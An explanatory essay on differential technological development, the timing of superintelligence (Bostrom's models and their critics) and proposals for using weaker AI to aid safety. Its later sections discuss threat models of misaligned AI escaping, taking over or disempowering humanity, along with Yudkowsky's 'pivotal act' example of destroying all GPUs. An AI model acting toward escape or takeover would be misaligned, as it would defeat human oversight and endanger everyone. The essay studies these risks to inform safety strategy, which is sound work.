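# Using advanced AI to speed up protective technologies, and whether dedicated organisations should do it

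## What is differential technological development, and how does AI enter it?

Differential technological development is a strategy for lowering large-scale risk by changing the order in which technologies arrive. The aim is to speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones so that, for instance, a vaccine exists before anyone can build the virus it stops. The idea grew out of the study of existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Writers on science funding, biosecurity and artificial intelligence have since taken it up, and some now think AI may be the best way to carry it out.

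The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). He proposed to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that "ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". His main example was molecular nanotechnology, which is still hypothetical and would use machines called assemblers to build structures with atomic precision. Bostrom considered a case in which an assembler makes it easy to build tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild and destroy the biosphere, but much harder to build an "immune system" that could stop them. He wanted defences to be in place before many independent powers acquired the offensive capability, because a secret that many parties share is extremely hard to contain. For biotechnology, he wanted to develop vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics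 early, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

He focused on the order in which technologies are developed because he thought that some people would evade any ban. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals still achieves most of its benefit if a few people break it, but a single violation of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could end humanity.

### The technology completion conjecture

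The strategy assumes that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will sooner or later gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom (2009) called this the Technological Completion Conjecture in *The Future of Humanity*. The conjecture is about capabilities and leaves open which devices will provide them. If funders neglect one route to a capability, researchers may reach it by another, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. On this view, funding decisions affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does. People who have a capability may still use it in different ways, or not at all.

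Bostrom pointed out two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with indefinite effort. Or people might be able to develop some technology but never do so, even though research continues. The second possibility matters more for policy, since a ban that held forever would be an example of it.

*Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter by Anders Sandberg, reviews many attempts to ban or restrict technologies. Control tends to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single body makes and enforces the decisions. Bans on human reproductive cloning have held largely because demand is so low. American export controls on encryption in the 1990s failed because code is easy to copy and carry. None of the bans was completely effective. A deadly technology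 that needs only a small, cheap laboratory is therefore among the hardest to ban, and an imperfect ban on it may not be enough.

The researcher Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), thinks that Bostrom's paper dismissed bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a door lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition made some kinds of nuclear technology so costly that nobody built them, or built them only much later. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, which the United States has used to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen guesses that copying those machines might take well over a decade. These points are fair, but they do little to weaken the case for differential technological development. A decade's delay would give people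 time to build a defence first, and Nielsen himself treats bans as one of the strategy's tools. Bostrom had already moved some way towards this view in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which argued that stopping all technological development is hopeless but that forgoing particular dangerous lines of research can make sense.

The same paper explains why order would matter even if every possible technology were bound to arrive. A protective technology that arrives before the threat it counters removes the period of exposure. If it cannot arrive first, a shorter gap means less time relying on other countermeasures or luck. Society may also be better able to manage an invention that arrives later.

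Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and says that if they had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. Solar power is a real case of people deliberately speeding up a safer technology. Module prices have fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total volume shipped, and persistent investment, at first in an uncompetitive product, produced the volume that lowered them. Cryptographers are now attempting something similar by building encryption that can withstand quantum computers before such computers are powerful enough to break today's codes.

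### Four kinds of technology

Bostrom's definition sorts technologies into dangerous and beneficial ones. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) shifted attention to how technologies affect one another. They say a funder or regulator should look for a pair of technologies where one reduces the risk from the other and somebody can affect their relative timing. Their forum post announcing the paper, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, gives four categories. The examples below come from Sandberg, one of the paper's five authors.

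| Category | What the technology does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes insidious harm, or could cause a catastrophe | Research that makes dangerous pathogens more transmissible |
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology so that it does less harm | Permissive action links, which guard nuclear weapons against misuse |
| Defensive | Lowers the risk and leaves the risky technology as it is | Seat belts and airbags |
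| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Clean energy in place of fossil fuels |

A safety technology works only if the people who control the risky technology adopt it, and they may not want to. Sandberg notes that the American military resented permissive action links (code locks on nuclear weapons), that installation lagged for years after the order, and that officers may have set the codes to all zeros. A defensive technology such as a vaccine doesn't need the cooperation of whoever holds the pathogen.

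Sandbrink and colleagues make modest claims for the approach. It requires foreseeing a technology's effects and changing its timing, and they find both "sometimes viable". The paper's first version presented the approach as a principle of responsible innovation, but the revised abstract describes it as one way to generate options, which then need wider scrutiny.

### Neighbouring terms

Several related terms are in use. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon use *differential intellectual progress* to extend the strategy from technology to ideas. They argue that insight that reduces risk, including philosophical and strategic insight, should advance faster than insight that increases it. *D/acc* comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who argued in a 2023 essay for accelerating defensive technology. His "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic,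 and he is wary of protections that concentrate power. The investor Matt Clifford has used the name *def/acc* to promote start-ups that build defensive technology, although people use the term loosely and *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an online essay, credits it to Buterin as well. *Differential AI development* means advancing AI safety methods and protective applications ahead of dangerous AI capabilities.

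### Who "we" are, and what counts as defensive

All of these terms assume that people can tell a protective technology from a dangerous one, and Nielsen doubts that this is generally possible in advance. A country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack relies on weapons of mass destruction, but its purpose is to deter others from striking first. Many analysts argued that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, though it looked purely defensive, would make the United States more able, and so more likely, to strike first. Some well-informed people have told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are "obviously" defensive, because they might help humans keep pace with AI, while others have told him the reverse, because companies or governments might use them to dominate individuals. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side, though Nielsen thinks vaccines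 are clearly protective on balance.

One of his examples is weaker than the rest. He says that Bostrom treats geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as obviously offensive, while others consider it a remedy for global warming. But Bostrom's 2019 warning covered only forms of geoengineering that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate on their own.

The underlying difficulty is usually called the dual-use problem. *The Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a narrow definition, under which research is dual-use if it aims at civilian benefit and can also serve military purposes. Writers on biosecurity and AI often use the term more broadly, for anything that can both help and harm. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* compares three technologies and concludes that no single definition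 fits them all. A dual-use technology has no fixed place in the order in which technologies should be developed, because its net effect depends on who holds it, what else they hold and which rules bind them.

Bostrom raised the question of who does the sequencing in 2002, when he wrote that how much "we" can affect the rate and order of development depends on how one defines "we". Most of the passage concerns humanity as a whole. But he also counts advances that help offence and defence equally as advantageous when responsible countries make them, because they increase "our technological superiority over our potential enemies". Here "our" refers to one side in a rivalry, and a rival could apply the same rule and reach the opposite ranking. Nielsen adds that the strategy, by assuming that the cure for technology is more technology, shifts influence within societies towards the people who build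 it.

Supporters have answers to both problems, and the answer about "we" is the better one. In 2019 Bostrom addressed the advice to any altruistic researcher, funder, entrepreneur, regulator or legislator, none of whom needs to control what the rest of humanity does. Sandberg argues that this can work because a protective technology needs only one funder who judges correctly and pays for it. Holding back a dangerous technology requires every capable actor to abstain, and the more actors there are, the more likely it is that one will misjudge the risk and go ahead. Protective technologies can therefore be sped up without general agreement, but delaying dangerous ones still requires something close to a collective "we".

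When classifying technologies as protective or dangerous, supporters mostly point to clear cases. Bostrom wants nobody to work on bioweapons, or on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bombs easier to produce. He would boost monitoring of disease outbreaks and tools for detecting secret weapons programmes. Sandberg concedes that foresight often fails. Soviet military censors saw no value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar and let him publish it, and American engineers then used it to design a stealth bomber. He thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. Nielsen advises re-evaluating each line of work regularly and getting independent assessments from varied sources.

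These replies defend the strategy successfully for the many technologies that have one main, direct effect, but they are much weaker for broad enabling technologies. Good classification also does not help where protective technology is far harder to build than destructive technology, or where attack keeps the advantage even once both sides' technology is mature. Bostrom accepts that differential development does not solve these cases by itself.

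### AI as a risk and as labour

AI is about as broad as an enabling technology can be. Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* describes it as easy to apply to civilian or military systems and hard to contain, and notes that civilian developers do not design with military uses in mind. In this report, *superintelligence* means an AI system that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field. In a shorter essay, also titled *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom reasoned that it would be the last invention humans need to make, since it would surpass them at invention too. *Advanced AI* means any AI that can do a substantial share of skilled research or engineering work, whether or not it is superintelligent.

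AI first enters the strategy as a risky technology that should come after its safeguards. Sandberg expects disaster if powerful AI arrives before a method of making it safe, so research on alignment, which aims to give AI systems motives compatible with human flourishing, should run ahead of research on capability. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) maps the arguments in Bostrom's 2014 book and shows the principle of differential technological development supporting a slower approach to machine superintelligence. The principle also appears on both sides of the dispute over enhancing human cognition, because enhancement might hasten superintelligence but might also help people learn to control it.

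AI could also do the work of building protective technologies. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because he thought it would help reduce other risks. Nielsen suspects few people today would class work on superintelligence as differential technological development, but he finds it at least plausible that the strategy cannot succeed without superintelligence.

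He also objects that AI makes matters worse if it helps offence more than defence. Suppose that a weapon is 8 years of work away and the defence against it is 12, which leaves 4 years of exposure. If AI doubles the speed of all research, the weapon takes 4 years and the defence 6, so the exposure halves to 2 years, but the weapon still comes first. If AI instead quadruples the speed of weapons work and speeds up defensive work by only 20%, the weapon takes 2 years and the defence 10, so the exposure doubles to 8 years. If the weapon needs $A$ years and the defence $D$, and AI speeds them up by factors of $k_A$ and $k_D$, the defence arrives first only if $k_D/k_A > D/A$. In this example, AI would have to speed up defensive work more than 1.5 times as much as weapons work.

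## Would reaching superintelligence first lower the total risk?

If AI speeds up weapons as well as defences, one response is to bring forward the most capable AI of all and let it deal with the other dangers. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made this case in a single paragraph. The rival technology he had in mind was advanced nanotechnology, which he feared people would use in war or terrorism. His reasoning has five steps:

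1. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take that gamble at some point.
2. Once it exists, superintelligence could reduce or eliminate other existential risks, including the risk from nanotechnology.
3. If superintelligence comes first, humanity faces the risk from superintelligence and may avoid the risk from nanotechnology.
4. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces the risk from nanotechnology and then, if it survives, the risk from superintelligence as well.
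5. The overall risk therefore seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

Reaching superintelligence first could lower the total risk even if superintelligence were far more dangerous than nanotechnology, because humanity runs the risk from superintelligence in either order, and the order only affects whether it runs the risk from nanotechnology too. Bostrom warned that a well-meaning team could give the system the wrong goal, such as making paperclips, and that it might then turn the whole Earth into paperclip factories. But developing superintelligence "with great care" conflicts with developing it "as soon as possible", and he did not say how much speed to give up for how much care.

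### Step risks and state risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom kept the preferred order but put less weight on speed, which he considered less important than the order. He still wanted superintelligence to arrive before technologies such as advanced nanotechnology, because it would reduce the risks from nanotechnology but not vice versa. He also pointed out that the 2003 argument assumed that creating superintelligence is equally risky whenever it happens. He expected the risk to fall over the decades as people worked out how to control such a system, so a later arrival could be better even though it leaves more time for other catastrophes.

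The book distinguishes two kinds of risk. People run a *step risk* once, when they make a transition, and hurrying does not necessarily reduce it. For example, running across a minefield is no safer than walking. A *state risk* accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, like the yearly chance of an asteroid strike or a nuclear war. The first deployment of superintelligence is mostly a step risk. Delay may lower that risk by giving safety researchers more time, but it also prolongs humanity's exposure to the state risks that superintelligence could end.

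One of the book's arguments, in Betz's reconstruction, favours starting research early. On this argument, society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early will take longer to finish, because the enabling technologies are less developed, and so will give people more years to prepare. This is a reason to start early and go slowly. It doesn't support finishing sooner, and it has little force now that large efforts are under way.

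### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction and some other technology carries a 5% risk. Suppose also that superintelligence, if it goes well, reduces the other technology's risk to 0.5%.

| Order | Calculation | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence first | 0.90 × 0.995 | 89.6% |
| Other technology first, AI risk still 10% | 0.95 × 0.90 | 85.5% |
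| Other technology first, AI risk down to 5% | 0.95 × 0.95 | 90.3% |

Building superintelligence first wins by about four percentage points if its risk stays the same. If the delay gives safety researchers time to cut the AI risk below about 5.7%, the better order reverses. In general, let $a$ be the AI risk if superintelligence comes first, $a'$ the AI risk if it comes second, $n$ the other technology's risk and $f$ the fraction of that risk which superintelligence removes. Waiting is better when

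$$(1-n)(1-a') > (1-a)\,[1-(1-f)\,n].$$

If $a' = a$, superintelligence should come first whenever it reduces the other risk at all, which is the 2003 argument. If $a'$ is lower than $a$, whether it should come first depends on how much lower.

State risks work in a similar way. Suppose that humanity faces a background risk of 0.1% a year, that superintelligence would end this risk, and that people consider waiting 20 years to build it. The chance of surviving the wait is $0.999^{20}$, or about 98%, so waiting lowers the total risk only if it cuts the AI risk from 10% to below about 8.2%. This is an easier target than 5.7%, because the background risk adds up to only about 2% over the 20 years.

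### Testing the premises

Bostrom's claim that somebody will probably build superintelligence leaves out the option of never building it. If a permanent ban were possible, humanity in the example would face only the other technology's 5% risk and survive with 95% probability, which is higher than in any of the table's three rows. However, a ban would leave the state risks in place. At 0.1% a year, after about 59 years they would cancel the ban's advantage over building superintelligence first. A permanent ban would therefore also require steady work on the other dangers.

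The claim that superintelligence would reduce other risks assumes that the system is aligned and that someone uses it for protection. The 10% in the example is the risk that alignment fails, but an aligned system could still do little for most people. In 2003 Bostrom himself warned that its creators might build it to serve only a small group. If there is only a 50% chance that they use it to protect everyone, the expected reduction in the other risk falls from 90% to 45%. The chance of survival if superintelligence comes first then drops to 87.5%, and waiting is better if it cuts the AI risk below about 7.9%.

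Reaching superintelligence first also wouldn't prevent the development of nanotechnology. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee, including mature nanotechnology and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power. He is therefore arguing that a superintelligence would handle these technologies better than people would. Whether it would depends on its goals and on who directs it.

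The example assumes that the other technology's risk doesn't depend on progress in AI, which is doubtful. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) suggests that as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, specialised systems could spread the ability to make new bioweapons, enable swarms of autonomous drones or raise the stakes between states enough to start a major war. Some of the danger that superintelligence is supposed to remove may therefore come from the weaker AI built on the way to it. Nobody can skip that stage, so hurrying towards superintelligence also brings these dangers forward, though it may shorten how long people are exposed to them.

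The answer depends mostly on how much delay helps safety work. A simple timing model shows how to weigh that benefit against the background risk.

### How long should people wait?

The model is one of several that Bostrom summarises. It assumes that people can build superintelligence whenever they choose. An aligned system secures humanity's future for good, a misaligned one causes extinction, and the only aim is to make the good outcome as likely as possible. Let $\lambda$ be the yearly risk of extinction from everything else, and let $p(t)$ be the probability that a system built at time $t$ is aligned. The chance of success from building at time $t$ is

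$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}\,p(t).$$

Waiting a little longer helps as long as $p'(t)/p(t) > \lambda$, which means that the chance of alignment is growing, in proportional terms, faster than the background risk is accumulating. Now suppose that the risk of misalignment falls at a steady rate $\delta$. The best time to build comes when that risk has dropped to

$$r^* = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \delta}.$$

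If the risk is already below $r^*$, further delay only makes things worse.

If safety improves by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the acceptable AI risk, $r^*$, is about 1%. Starting from a 10% AI risk, people would wait about 23 years, and their chance of success would rise from 90% to about 97%. If the background risk were 1% a year, $r^*$ would be about 9%, so they would wait only about a year. Under a constant background risk, building always becomes better than waiting at some point, however dangerous the system is, because otherwise some other catastrophe will eventually happen.

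These results imply that sharing safety techniques can sometimes increase the total risk, because whoever decides whether to deploy may accept more AI risk than is best for humanity. A government that fears for its own survival in a nuclear war, for example, may use a much higher $\lambda$ than humanity as a whole should. Suppose it would accept an AI risk of 9% when the best threshold for humanity is 1%. A new safety technique that cuts the risk from 12% to 8% could then persuade the government to deploy, and humanity would face an 8% risk now when it could have waited for a lower one.

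The model also includes a benefit of protective technologies that is missing from the 2003 argument. Better defences against pandemics or nuclear war lower $\lambda$, which makes it less risky to wait for safer AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, a forum essay, recommends work on such defences, along with AI safety and governance, as robustly positive.

The model leaves out a lot, including bad but survivable futures (its only outcomes are complete success and extinction) and any change in background risk as AI improves. Its most useful result is that the decision depends on two rates, but nobody has measured either one well.

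### Bostrom's 2026 argument for moving quickly

Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is much more favourable to speed, but it answers a different question. It takes a *person-affecting* standpoint, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Its calculations therefore treat extinction as bad because everyone alive would die early, and don't count the loss of all later generations. An *impersonal* standpoint would also count the future generations that may or may not come to exist. Bostrom leaves that analysis for future work, which the preamble to the forum version says "might never get done".

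From this standpoint, ordinary death becomes the main cost of delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could develop treatments for disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, which is how long they would live if their yearly chance of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the alternative is never to build it, launching immediately raises life expectancy as long as

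$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

where $x$ is the probability that everyone dies. This holds for any $x$ below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety improves. The best delay depends on the starting risk, on the rate of safety progress and on how much people discount the future. These are some of his results:

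| Starting AI risk | Yearly fall in AI risk | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If progress is fast, the risk soon becomes low. If it is slow, many people die before waiting reduces the risk much. Discounting can favour waiting because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries of life but barely reduces the weight given to dying soon. When a 50% risk falls by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

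The simple timing model explains why these delays are so short. A person with 40 years left on average faces a yearly risk of death of about 2.5%. If $\lambda$ is set to that figure and safety improves by 10% a year, the acceptable AI risk is 20%. One of Bostrom's fuller models includes discounting, a better quality of life after AGI and some aversion to risk. In that model, people who start with a 50% AI risk and the same rate of progress launch when the risk has fallen to 20.6%. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival, and put the background risk of extinction at 0.1% a year, would wait until the AI risk was about 1%.

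Bostrom's advice to go fast and then pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a model with two phases. In the first phase, before AGI exists, safety researchers can study only its predecessors. In the second, AGI exists but nobody has fully deployed it, so they can study the real system and use its abilities to speed up their work. He assumes that AI risk falls during this second phase at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. Because the risk falls fastest at first, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. When people can also control how fast they reach AGI, it is often best to get there sooner and use part of the time saved for the pause.

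The rates in this schedule are assumptions, not measurements, but the schedule is still useful because it can also be used in the model that counts only survival. If a system starts with a 20% risk and the slower rate of 5% a year applies for the five-year stretch, Bostrom's person-affecting calculation, which includes a 3% discount rate, gives a pause of 1.3 years. For the same system, if the aim is only to avoid extinction and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best pause is about 33 years. Most of the benefit comes early. The chance of survival is about 89% with a pause of 1.3 years, 91% with 6.3 years and 92% with 33 years. If the background risk is 1% a year, the best pause for survival is also 1.3 years. So a short pause can be right from either standpoint, but from the impersonal one only if the background risk is high.

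Safety tests can delay a launch or bring it forward. Bostrom models people who don't know how risky their system is and test it as they improve it. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. In another, where safety progress is faster in the later years, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and leaves slightly more risk. People do better in both scenarios because they can launch when the results are good and wait when they are bad, if those in charge are willing to act on them.

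Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He finds a pause more attractive when a leading developer uses up its own lead over competitors, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. He worries that a government moratorium could push the work into military programmes or become permanent. These concerns also apply from the impersonal standpoint, since a badly run pause could raise the AI risk.

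### Objections to the 2026 paper

Much of the criticism concerns Bostrom's decision to count only existing people. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's statement of this limit "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets him publish an argument for haste and then disown the recommendation. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, habryka compared the standpoint to that of a sociopath who would kill anyone to avoid dying. He added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

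Bostrom replied that he thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a sensible moral outlook, not the whole of it, and that he wants to work out what it implies, as his earlier papers did for the impersonal view. He also said that governments act more as if they cared about present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepted this but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He also objected that the paper's conclusion states the surgery analogy without conditions. Bostrom is entitled to study one standpoint at a time, but the critics are right that readers could easily take "swift to harbor" as advice that takes everything that matters into account.

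Häggström says in Bostrom's models, launching immediately is sometimes best even when the risk of disaster is 95%. This is true only if safety never improves and people don't discount the future. If the risk falls by just 1% a year, the best delay is about 31 years. This figure corrects an error that another commenter found in Bostrom's table.

Häggström and Jan Kulveit, who also commented on the forum version, object that the calculations leave out what existing people want. Many want their children to have good lives and the world to continue, however long they themselves live. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but that people also have ageing parents, whose interests favour an earlier one. He agreed that a wish for the world to continue belongs in the impersonal analysis he had set aside.

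A commenter who rebuilt the basic model showed how much this omission matters. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, existing people do best if the launch is 8 months away, with a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years and expect about 1,008 years. An immediate launch is then not the best choice in any of the cases in Bostrom's first timing table. This may be the most damaging objection, because it works within his framework and adds only a modest concern for the future.

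Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. When Kulveit objected that the surgery analogy puts a social planner in charge of the patient, Bostrom answered that one can analyse a choice without saying who should make it. He added that the real decision will probably come out of processes that are not fully legitimate, so he prefers to ask how people can improve it at the margin. This is a fair defence of the calculations, but it leaves open whether a developer may expose everyone else to the risk. The surgery analogy doesn't settle that question, because the patient would have agreed to the operation.

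Other commenters questioned the range of outcomes in the models. One argued that AI controlled by a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. The models leave out such futures, and including them would make an early launch less attractive. Another noted that a medical breakthrough without superintelligence would make the best delay much longer, but that Bostrom never estimates how likely one is. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) or in treatments for ageing would be a good reason to wait longer. He thinks few people will choose cryonics and says that research on ageing has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees that possibility as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

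## Is superintelligence needed, or would weaker AI do?

In Bostrom's models, only superintelligence removes the other dangers to humanity. If weaker AI could do much of that protective work, people would have less reason to rush to build the most dangerous system. Writers on AI safety disagree about how much weaker AI could achieve and what problems people must solve before they can rely on it. Most focus mainly on the danger that somebody builds a misaligned superintelligence. Their answers fall into four groups.

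| Answer | Capability required | What people must solve first | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive act | AI that can stop every rival developer | Alignment of a very powerful system, at the first attempt | Weaker AI greatly lowers the danger through many small contributions |
| A middle range | AI that can do top-level safety research but cannot disempower humanity | Checks on the AI's work and limits on what it can do | No such range exists, or AI passes through it too fast |
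| Narrow tools | Excellent forecasting, advice and negotiation, without the ability to automate AI research | A workable line between permitted and restricted AI | Anyone can cheaply turn the permitted tools into AI researchers |
| Human work first | None at first, since people do the work | Alignment itself, perhaps after enhancing human intelligence | AI produces alignment research that people can verify and that holds for stronger systems |

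### One decisive act

Some researchers think only a very powerful system can do enough, because it would have to perform a *pivotal act*. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work, defines this as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. Researchers mostly use the term for events that secure a good outcome from AI or make one far more likely. This excludes curing cancer but includes scanning the brains of fifty researchers and running them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, which would let each of them do about 27 years of alignment work every day.

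Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the main argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022):

1. About two years after one developer can build AI capable of destroying the world, five more will be able to.
2. A careful developer who builds only weak, safe AI does nothing to stop the others.
3. Somebody must therefore use AI to stop them. Yudkowsky's example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which people train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and uses it only to show roughly how much power the task would take.
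4. People can't do anything of the kind today, because those who would resist are about as capable as they are. An AI that could do it would need abilities well beyond theirs, and such a system is dangerous unless it is aligned.

He concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts". On alignment, he would accept a system that does the job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks developers are not on course to achieve even that.

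The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts much of this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), including that AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. But he thinks no single act needs to be pivotal. Aligned AI could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take up the money and opportunities that a misaligned AI would otherwise use to grow. He also expects AI to become useful for alignment before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. AI that can propose ideas, find problems in them and suggest changes should arrive well before AI that can double the pace of AI research. By the time AI can do the latter, it should also be greatly speeding up alignment research.

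Arbital's entry uses the analogy of drawing from a deck in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are catastrophic ones. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable, but not pivotal". Yet eighty improvements of one percentage point would also take the chance from 10% to 90%. Arbital keeps its definition of "pivotal" narrow so that researchers can't present easy projects, such as a paper on unemployed lorry drivers, as decisive for humanity's future. This is a good reason to look for large effects, but it doesn't show that they must come from one act.

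Small contributions don't automatically stop the least careful developer. A better alignment method helps only those who use it, so some contributions have to lead to restraint, for example by persuading governments to act. Christiano admits that this would require a kind of cooperation that has often failed, but he still gives it better odds than Yudkowsky gives survival. He adds that a company able to restrict everyone's computers by force could also dictate a new world order, and that states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Andrew Critch's essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* likewise argues that a process spread across many institutions would be safer than a single lab planning to do everything itself, because of how labs and militaries would react to each other. Yudkowsky is right that somebody has to stop a reckless developer, but he gives little reason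 to think only an AI with overwhelming power could do it.

### Carlsmith's sweet spot

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed the idea of many contributions in a 2025 essay on what he calls "AI for AI safety". He means any strategy that relies on AI labour to deal with the alignment problem and does not assume that humans must first make radical progress on it by themselves. AI labour could strengthen three *security factors*:

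- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. AI could run alignment experiments, or secure computer networks so that a rogue AI would find it harder to escape and spread.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step in AI development would be. AI could design tests, make forecasts and check a developer's case that its system is safe.
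- **Capability restraint** is the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it. AI could help negotiators find acceptable deals, or help engineers build monitors into chips so that rivals can verify that the others are complying.

Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI does AI research, which produces better AI, which does more AI research. In the safety loop, people use AI they can safely control to strengthen the security factors, and stronger security factors let them safely use more capable AI. If the capabilities loop outpaces the safety loop, developers end up with AI they can't control. People can prevent this by speeding up the safety loop or restraining the capabilities loop, but restraint also deprives the safety loop of better AI.

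The *sweet spot* is the range in which AI is capable enough to improve the security factors radically, but has no realistic option of disempowering humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Carlsmith sees a case for pausing in this range if people can hold AI back for only a limited time. If AI in the sweet spot made safety researchers ten times as productive, a one-year pause would yield ten years of work at the old pace, compared with one year if the pause came before such AI existed. Pausing after the sweet spot would mean working with AI that could take over if it chose to. Bostrom also favours a late pause, but he would start it once AGI exists, whether or not people could still contain it.

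Carlsmith does not think this settles the matter. Early efforts at restraint may make later ones easier, by building institutions, habits and alliances, rather than using up a fixed supply. He also says that a plan to race ahead and stop at the last moment deserves scepticism. The sweet spot, where AI can help radically but cannot yet take over, might not exist, or might be so narrow that AI passes through it almost immediately. People might also fail to get useful work out of the AI while it is in that range. Better precautions would widen the range, and AI could help to build them.

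John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, criticised the framework in the comments. He thought Carlsmith should have classified the ways real systems might fail, not the worries people voice in current debates. He also questioned the comparison between the most capable AI a developer has built and the most capable AI it can safely use, because each developer has its own limit and humanity's survival depends on all of them. The limit also depends on how well a developer organises itself, so the AI it can safely use in practice may be far less capable than the AI it could safely use if it made no mistakes.

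Carlsmith replied that he had acknowledged these complications in an earlier essay and had deliberately simplified the picture. He asked which dangers his list had missed, and Wentworth doesn't name one in his first complaint. The point about many developers is a stronger objection, because a sweet spot is of little use to a careful company if a careless one moves past it a few months later.

### Narrow tools

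The philosopher William MacAskill proposes that governments control which abilities AI acquires. He makes the case in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, an unfinished note from the research organisation Forethought. Most plans for an international AI project would give that project a monopoly on all frontier development. MacAskill objects that this would block the most helpful AI along with the most dangerous.

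He considers the ability to do AI research, including chip design, the most worrying capability. He expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can fully automate that research. Systems that people can easily control would soon give way to superintelligence, institutions would have little time to respond, and a small lead over rivals could become a decisive one. He would therefore allow only the international project to do training runs that both use more than a set amount of computation and aim to produce AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or create other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes.

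At the same time, governments would use tools such as the prizes and purchase commitments discussed later to encourage AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, rapid education and finding agreements that benefit both sides. MacAskill calls these abilities "artificial wisdom". He hopes AI will surpass humans in these fields by as much as the best programs do in chess before anyone has AI that is superhuman at everything. Some of these tools would be worth sharing with a rival, since both sides gain from AI that finds a treaty they can accept. He also thinks other countries would feel less pressure to race if they could use most kinds of advanced AI.

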